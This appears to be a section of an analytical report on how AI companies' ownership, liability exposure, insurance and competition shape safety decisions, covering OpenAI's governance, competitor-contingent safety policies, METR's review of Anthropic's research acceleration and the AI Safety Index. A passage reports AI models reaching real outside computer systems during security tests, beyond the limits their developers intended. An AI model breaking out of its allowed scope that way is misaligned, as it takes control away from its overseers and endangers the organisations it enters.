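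In ordinary cases, though, Altman or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, but two people with a role in safety do not. Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, sits only on the foundation's board, and Paul Christiano attends the company's board meetings without a vote.

The foundation's wealth also depends on the company. It owns 26% of OpenAI, a stake worth about $325 billion at investors' November 2026 valuation. If the committee delayed a model and the company's value fell by 10%, the foundation would have about $32 billion less to spend on charity. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that in such a position "it’s hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

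A board with the formal power to dismiss a chief executive may also be unable to make the dismissal last. OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and investors pressed for his return. He returned four days later, and most of the directors who had removed him left. An independent review found that a breakdown in trust had caused the dismissal, not a concern about safety. The directors might have had more support if they had been stopping a dangerous release, but employees with valuable shares would have had the same financial reason to resist.

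xAI began as a public benefit corporation in Nevada but had given up that status by May 2024. Its present owner, SpaceX, raised $75 billion when it listed its own shares in June 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Before SpaceX took over xAI, Musk held nearly four-fifths of its votes with roughly two-fifths of its shares.

Zuckerberg holds about an eighth of Meta's shares but about 60% of its votes, and he is also the chief executive and chairman. No one inside the company could overrule him on a dangerous release. Google's founders, Page and Brin, together hold just over half of Alphabet's votes, but neither is chief executive. Microsoft has no controlling shareholder, so investors could replace its board, but they would be more likely to do so over lost profit than over a small risk to outsiders.

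### Trout's $20 billion test

Control matters less if the company would have to pay for whatever harm it caused. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Cristian Trout asked whether each developer could meet a sudden liability of $20 billion. He chose that figure because it is roughly the most insurers would cover for a single company. The largest individual policies, such as those for airlines and nuclear operators, each cover a few billion dollars, and a few companies hold several.

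Trout used finances from about the middle of 2025. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft each had net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars and could easily have paid. Startups such as Mistral, Cohere and Imbue probably could not, because they had little revenue and few assets that a court could sell. Their most valuable asset was their staff, who could leave. The table shows how the three largest startups have changed since.

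| Company | Position in mid-2025, according to Trout | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Worth about $60 billion; might have paid by raising more money | $131 billion on hand before its listing |
| OpenAI | Worth $300 billion but losing billions a year; unclear whether investors would have rescued it | Worth $1.25 trillion, so $20 billion is 1.6% of its value |
| xAI | Worth $80 billion; better placed because of Musk's fortune and its computing equipment | Part of SpaceX, which raised $75 billion in June |

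Anthropic now passes easily. The $131 billion comes from Mowshowitz, who also explains that the company's reported loss of about $80 billion in the first half of 2026 was mostly an accounting effect of having to revalue notes that investors could exchange for shares. Its cash flow in those months was positive, at $3.9 billion. OpenAI would probably pass if investors still wanted its shares after the accident. SpaceX could afford the bill for xAI, but if the AI business is a separate subsidiary, the accident's victims might have no claim on SpaceX. They would also have no claim on Musk's fortune unless he had done something that made him personally liable.

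The test has become easy for the leading companies to pass because their wealth has grown so fast. Already in 2025, Trout concluded that a shortage of assets was not the industry's main problem. This surprised him because he had earlier argued that it was. He doubts that Altman or Musk would act much differently if OpenAI and xAI had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of an accident.

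### Why Trout puts competition first

Trout thinks the race for customers distorts decisions more. Investors in 2025 valued OpenAI at about 75 times its yearly revenue and xAI at about 800 times, so they evidently expected enormous future profits. Several AI company leaders also believe that whoever builds human-level AI first will shape the future of humanity.

Like Tsoy, Trout expects competition to reward work on everyday errors. Work on a rare catastrophe brings no such advantage, and a company that is spending its cash quickly may feel unable to afford it. Trout cites a survey of AI researchers in which fewer respondents said society should give safety research "much more" priority when the questionnaire's examples of it included everyday problems such as biased decisions. He infers that companies neglect catastrophic risks in particular. But the respondents may have thought catastrophes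 more important than bias, without knowing what companies spend on either.

Anthropic's filing is better evidence for his view, because the company has the money to survive a slower year and still tells investors that it will fall behind unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI.

### A trillion-dollar loss

Anthropic's $131 billion would cover 13% of a $1 trillion liability, which is fifty times the liability in Trout's test. The listing raised another $81.3 billion, but part of that may have gone to existing shareholders, who also planned to sell stock in it.

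Victims might not get all of the cash, either. Anthropic has promised to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power, according to Mowshowitz. If the company went bankrupt before using any of it, and its suppliers claimed the full amount on equal terms with the victims, the victims would recover about $73 billion, or seven cents on the dollar. In practice the suppliers would claim less, because they could rent the computers to someone else.

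Insurance could not cover the shortfall. According to Trout's figures, all American property and casualty insurers together have about $1.1 trillion in spare capital, and they need it to cover hurricanes, fires and car crashes.

The owners could still have a strong reason to be careful, because they stand to lose Anthropic's future profits as well as its cash. Investors valued the company at $1.5 trillion when it listed. If a safety measure removed a 1% chance of an accident that destroyed the company and did $1 trillion of harm, it would be worth $10 billion to the world and $15 billion to the owners, so they should be willing to pay for it.

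The owners' interest in preventing an accident stops growing once the harm exceeds the value of the company. An accident that killed a million people would do $10 trillion of harm, if each life is valued at $10 million. Removing a 1% chance of it would be worth $100 billion to the world but no more than $15 billion to the owners. Their incentive to be careful is therefore adequate only for disasters that do harm up to about the value of the company, and only if such a disaster would ruin it. That depends on whether victims could make the company pay.

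### What insurers cover

AI developers already hold insurance against professional mistakes, such as an AI agent giving a client false information, and against injury and property damage. Some cyber policies might also pay if an agent created a security hole. Few of these policies mention AI, so an insurer could argue that they don't apply, although American courts tend to favour the customer when the wording is ambiguous. According to Trout, brokers expect existing policies to pay for most of the AI accidents seen so far.

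That may not last, because insurers have started to write AI exclusions into their contracts. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for much of the American industry, announced exclusions for generative AI in 2025.

Insurance policies already provide hardly any cover for a catastrophe. They almost always exclude war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, which are among the ways people fear AI could do the most damage. They also limit the payment for any single mistake. If the limit were $5 million and one mistake led to 50 lawsuits, the insurer would owe $5 million in total.

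According to Nolan, Anthropic tells investors that "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The company is therefore uninsured against the largest dangers it describes, and no insurer is checking its precautions against them. Trout has proposed that governments insure against disasters too large for the market and charge each developer a premium based on its risk. Nobody could collect on the policy after human extinction, but the premium would still act as a tax on the risk each developer creates, and the government could spend the money on safety research.

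### What the law makes developers pay for

In the United States, victims of an AI disaster would mostly rely on state law written for other kinds of accidents. To win a negligence case, they would have to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this caused their injuries. If a terrorist had used the model, the developer could argue that the terrorist was responsible.

Product liability claims are easier for victims, who need to prove only that a product was defective and harmed them. But when the alleged defect is in the design, courts often still consider what a reasonable company would have done. Courts have not settled whether an AI model is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a product liability claim over a teenager's suicide to proceed against the chatbot company Character.AI.

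Victims who lost money without being injured or having property damaged would often recover nothing. If an AI model shut down a power grid for a month, a shop whose food spoiled might have a claim, but one that only lost customers generally would not. A developer could therefore owe much less than the harm it caused, even if it had plenty of assets.

California's law on frontier AI, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation, but the law doesn't give victims of a catastrophe any new right to compensation.

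The European Union gives ordinary consumers more protection. Its new Product Liability Directive covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. Victims do not have to prove carelessness, and a court can presume that a product was defective if its complexity makes proof too difficult. The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of personal data, but not purely financial losses or damage to businesses.

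It also gives companies a defence if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, though member states can remove this defence in some circumstances. A developer would try to use it if its AI system failed in a way nobody had seen before. This would be harder if the developer had warned of such a failure in a prospectus, so disclosing a risk can leave a company more exposed to liability.

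In 2025, the European Commission withdrew a second proposal, which would have made it easier to sue AI companies for negligence. Under the AI Act, the Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide yearly revenue, but the money does not go to victims.

Neither legal system can collect damages for a catastrophe after a company has run out of money. Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, proposes collecting some beforehand. Suppose an AI accident does $1 million of harm, and a court finds that it had a one-in-10,000 chance of becoming a $1 trillion disaster. The court would add $100 million in punitive damages, which is the expected cost of the disaster that didn't happen. Developers would then have a reason to prevent near misses. American judges might not allow it, because the Supreme Court has said that punitive damages of ten or more times the actual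 harm will rarely be constitutional, and these would be a hundred times the harm.

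## How AI companies have acted when speed and caution conflicted

If founders' temperament or startup finance makes AI companies careless, the developers that grew with venture capital should be less careful than Google, Meta and Microsoft. The most useful evidence comes from decisions in which caution would have required a company to give up money, time or its lead over rivals.

### Safety policies that depend on rivals

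Most frontier safety frameworks, the companies' own plans for managing severe risks, set thresholds for what a model can do before extra precautions apply. For example, a company promises to have certain safeguards in place before it releases a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon. Twelve companies published or updated frameworks in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, though most risk management in the industry is still voluntary.

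OpenAI's charter, quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025), commits the company to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. OpenAI is still competing, and it decides for itself whether a rival has come that close.

Later policies point the other way, because they let a company do less if its rivals do less.

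| Company | Date | What the policy allows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | October 2024 | Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones |
| Google DeepMind | February 2025 | Google DeepMind's use of its own protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
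| Anthropic | February 2026 | Anthropic commits itself to the strictest measures only if other developers adopt them too |

OpenAI said that before loosening its requirements, it would have to confirm that the danger had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

Each clause is defensible on its own, since one company's safeguard prevents little harm if criminals can use another company's unguarded model. Together, though, the clauses let every company lower its safeguards to the level of the least careful developer. Suppose five companies have such clauses, and each has an independent 10% chance per year of being ready to drop an important safeguard first. There is a 41% chance that at least one will do so in a given year, and the others would then have grounds to follow.

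Anthropic's February 2026 change to its safety policy drew the most criticism. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy matched levels of capability with the safeguards needed to keep risk acceptable, and included a commitment to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It gave up the commitment before facing this situation, which it acknowledges "has not yet arisen".

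Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, defended the change by saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. An Anthropic employee, writing personally in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, pointed out that the policy had always let the company drop key commitments if rivals did not adopt similar ones. But Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word. The 2024 clause supports the employee on the formal point, but a commitment that lapses when rivals race can't restrain a company during a race, when it would matter most.

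Anthropic had changed a standard at a convenient moment before. In May 2025, it dropped protection against sophisticated insiders from its security requirements, eight days before releasing the first model those requirements applied to. It may have found the old standard impractical, but the timing recalls Feynman's finding that NASA had relaxed its safety criteria.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. By mid-2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had endorsed the option of a pause, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time under terms that everyone could verify. Their proposals did not define what would start or end a pause.

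### Hurried tests and late reports

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI gave some testers six months with GPT-4 but only days with newer models. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that testers found some of its dangerous abilities only after two months. The Washington Post had reported in 2024 that OpenAI compressed GPT-4o's safety tests into a single week and sent out invitations to the launch party before the tests began. OpenAI denied cutting corners and said that automation had made its tests more efficient. Automation may have done so, but automated tests mainly find problems that someone thought to look for.

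Google and the startup xAI have both been late to publish safety reports on new models. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its report about three weeks later, explaining that the model was still experimental. That summer, xAI published its report on Grok 4 about six weeks after releasing the model.

Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint safety board to review major releases. In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval. Microsoft denied this when the New York Times asked about it in 2024, then confirmed it after the article appeared. The complaint came from a former OpenAI employee and was about Microsoft, the established partner.

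### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported the same month that the team never received close to 20% and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests.

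OpenAI's promise of 20% of its computing power was smaller than it sounded, because it covered only what the company had in 2023. If OpenAI's computing power later grew thirtyfold, the promised amount would be less than 1% of the new total. OpenAI did not disclose its 2023 total or how it would count the research, so outsiders could not check whether it was keeping the promise.

OpenAI kept other safety researchers after dissolving the team, and may have decided that those researchers could do the work better. But alignment research on future AI earns nothing today, and the same chips could have served customers or trained the next product. This decision is the closest in this record to a direct choice between speed and caution, and by Fortune's account OpenAI chose speed even though caution would have required only a modest sacrifice.

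### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Anthropic's policy includes a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research. The company considers the threshold met if it observes or expects two years of normal progress in one year, and if automation plausibly accounts for much of the speedup. If effective computing power normally grows ninefold a year, that pace would mean 81-fold growth in a year.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, examined how fast Anthropic was improving its models. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic, held around fifteen interviews and studied internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March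 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times.

METR estimated that a combined score from many benchmarks rose at 1.9 times its earlier rate, though other reasonable assumptions gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. METR guesses that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October.

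The dates matter because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 14 August | Anthropic published a risk report that put the speed-up from AI below a factor of two |
| Early November | Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold |
| 5 November | METR published its assessment |
| 10 November | Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold |
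| 19 November | Anthropic's shares began trading |
| 30 November | Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models |

The August report described a significant speed-up, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic was less certain in a private version. Its central estimate was just under two, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated that one of the private report's main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

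*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR concluded Anthropic's public report "overall understates the level of acceleration". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. METR (2026) had also criticised Anthropic's previous report in May, because its conclusion about this risk rested partly on a staff survey that METR considered weak evidence.

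Anthropic evidently knew in August that the speed-up might exceed two, so ignorance doesn't explain the public wording. The wording could still have been an honest summary of a central estimate slightly below two. Ryan Greenblatt, an outside researcher who studies AI risk, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). But a reader of the public report could not have known how close to two Anthropic thought the speed-up was, and a company about to sell shares has a reason not to announce that it has crossed a danger threshold.

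Anthropic made that announcement nine days before trading began. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, it based the decision on what it expected from future models and its overall progress, not on current models. The day before the announcement, it had judged that its new Mythos 5.2 model had not met the threshold, though it said it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because one concerns a single model and the other the company's direction. The disclosure counts in Anthropic's favour, although METR had just published its findings and securities law would have made silence risky. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, had already written in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the threshold looked crossed.

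Crossing the threshold does not require Anthropic to stop. Its plan for this level includes ambitious security research, detailed logs of its AI development, alignment tests, and risk reports with outside review. It recommends a stricter standard for the industry, under which a developer should make a strong argument that even well-resourced states could not misuse or steal its models to cause a catastrophe, and that the models themselves are unlikely to cause one. Anthropic says it can't commit to meeting that standard unilaterally.

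Anthropic's research was also speeding up while Amodei called on the industry to slow down. He had written that AI's growing ability to build its successors should be pursued "very carefully, if at all". Wanting everyone to slow down is consistent with refusing to do so alone, but the refusal does not reduce the danger.

### Outside evaluators

Anthropic let METR publish unwelcome findings two weeks before its share sale, which is stronger evidence of good faith than a promise would be. The terms for METR's reviews had recently improved. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of an earlier, smaller review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), though it made no redactions. In October, Anthropic announced that METR staff would have access much like an employee's, and that it could remove certain confidential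 details from their reports but not block them. In November, OpenAI announced similar arrangements with METR and three other organisations, and kept the right to remove confidential details and ask for delays.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the details could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Withholding details that would speed up rivals is reasonable if speed is the danger, but those details are also commercially valuable, and outsiders can't tell which reason weighed more.

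METR could choose its own methods and tell readers where a redaction affected its conclusions. It takes no payment from the companies, though they give it free use of their models. It cannot delay a release, just as the nuclear industry's own inspectors could not shut down the Peach Bottom plant.

METR has also piloted risk assessments with Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, so established companies have accepted some outside scrutiny too. But the deeper access announced in late 2026 was at two companies that grew with venture capital.

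### Delayed and restricted releases

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and spent more than six months testing and adjusting it before release. Anthropic had a working chatbot that summer but held it back, partly because it feared starting a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November and built a large lead with consumers. Anthropic's decision did not prevent a race, and it may have cost the company more than the GPT-4 delay cost OpenAI.

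In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Such safeguards cost less than a delay, since the company can still sell the product. In 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, a model that could find and exploit unknown software flaws. In June it released a successor with safeguards, Fable 5, to the public. The US Commerce Department, which evidently took a stricter view of the release than Anthropic did, ordered Fable 5 suspended within days under export controls, citing national security.

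Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract because it would not allow unrestricted use of its model, objecting to its use for autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. This shows that the company was willing to give up revenue on principle, though over dangers other than losing control of AI.

The most recent example is Anthropic's pause of 30 November. Amodei wrote that the company had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Customers may move to rivals whose models keep improving, and new shareholders had owned the stock for less than two weeks when the pause began. A company that cared only about the next quarter's revenue would be unlikely to pause releases under these conditions.

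How much the pause reduces the danger depends on what the company keeps doing internally. Stopping general release protects the public against misuse of new models, but it does much less about the risk from AI that speeds up AI research, because that work happens before release. Brinsa notes that Anthropic's staff may already be using a model that the public never sees. If a company kept training and using such models, a pause in releases could even free computing power for faster research.

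### Models that entered outside systems

In 2026, AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google entered other organisations' computer systems. Several cases happened during security tests, when models reached real targets instead of simulated ones. METR investigated how OpenAI's agents behaved in one incident, which involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Two of the four developers grew with venture capital and two belong to established firms, so startup finance can't be the whole explanation. Incident counts are a poor guide to which company is most careless. If one company had four break-ins in 10,000 tests and another had one in 500, the second would have the higher rate, at 0.2% against 0.04%. Reporting incidents openly can also make a company look worse, as it can with product recalls.

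These cases are near misses for a larger loss of control, since the models acted outside the limits their developers intended but caused no catastrophe. They also suggest ordinary carelessness about test equipment, which a company could fix without slowing its research much. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's August risk report disclosed a similar lapse, an eleven-month gap in a filter against chemical and biological misuse that the company had failed to notice. Such a gap can last without anyone choosing speed over safety, but a company in a hurry may be slower to find it.

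### The AI Safety Index

In the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents and a survey of the companies. The index covers evidence up to 3 June, so it leaves out METR's assessment and Anthropic's pause.

| Company | Score out of 4.3 | Grade | Type of company | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | Venture-backed | Yes |
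| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | Venture-backed | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | Part of an established firm | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | Established | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | Venture-backed | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | Part of an established firm | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | Venture-backed | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | Startup owned by a hedge fund's founders | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | Venture-backed | No |

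The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places in the index. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, but companies also earn points for openness itself, and a company can be open about a risk without reducing it. On existential safety, which covers plans for controlling very advanced AI, Anthropic and OpenAI received a D+, Google DeepMind a D and all the others an F.

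The institute campaigns as well as grades, and it wants the index to put reputational pressure on companies to counter the pressure of competition. In November 2026 it published a statement condemning Anthropic for racing towards AI that improves itself, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). Some of its seven reviewers are also prominent critics. One of them, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, accused companies of planning to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". The reviewers' views may make all the grades lower than other experts would give, but they don't obviously explain why Anthropic ranks above Google or xAI below Meta. The institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the reviewers disagreed.

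### Startups compared with established companies

The five venture-backed companies average 1.36 in the index, almost the same as the 1.40 average for the three established ones. The startups' scores are spread across nearly the whole range. Their average would rise to 1.62 without Mistral and fall to about 1.0 without Anthropic. The comparison shows no sign of a very large effect of startup finance, and it includes too few companies to reveal a smaller one.

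The index also can't separate the influence of founders from that of venture funding, because founders run the venture-backed companies in the table. Meta is the most useful exception, as an established firm still run by its founder. It scored lower than Google DeepMind, which fits the founder explanation, but a co-founder still runs DeepMind too. Anthropic also complicates the comparison, because people worried about AI safety founded it and chose to work there. A venture-backed company with a different purpose might behave quite differently, as xAI's grade suggests.

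A larger problem is that startups can change how established companies behave. Google had a capable chatbot before OpenAI released ChatGPT but did not offer it widely. In December 2022 Jeff Dean, then Google's head of AI, told staff that the company had to move "more conservatively than a small startup" because mistakes would damage its reputation, CNBC reported. Within weeks Google planned to "recalibrate" the risk it would accept, according to the New York Times. Bloomberg reported that some employees thought Google's Bard chatbot was not ready because they worried about harmful advice, though not about extinction. The head of the company's AI governance group overruled them, and Google launched Bard in March 2023.

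Google's change of course supports the idea that established companies are more cautious when no startup is pressing them. It also means that similar behaviour today does not show that the startups are blameless, because a bold founder may have caused the problem by making every rival hurry. In the race experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, players also tended to take a risk right after their rival did.

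Outsiders also see only a few of the decisions that matter. They learn about a late report or a broken promise, but rarely about a dangerous experiment that a company cancelled or a warning that managers overruled without consequences. Employees who leave in anger give one side of a dispute, and companies describe their restraint in the best light.

No AI company has caused a catastrophe, but that is weak evidence of safety, as it was for the Shuttle after its first 24 flights. Even if the chance of a catastrophe had been 10% a year, the industry would have had a 66% chance of getting through the four years since ChatGPT without one.
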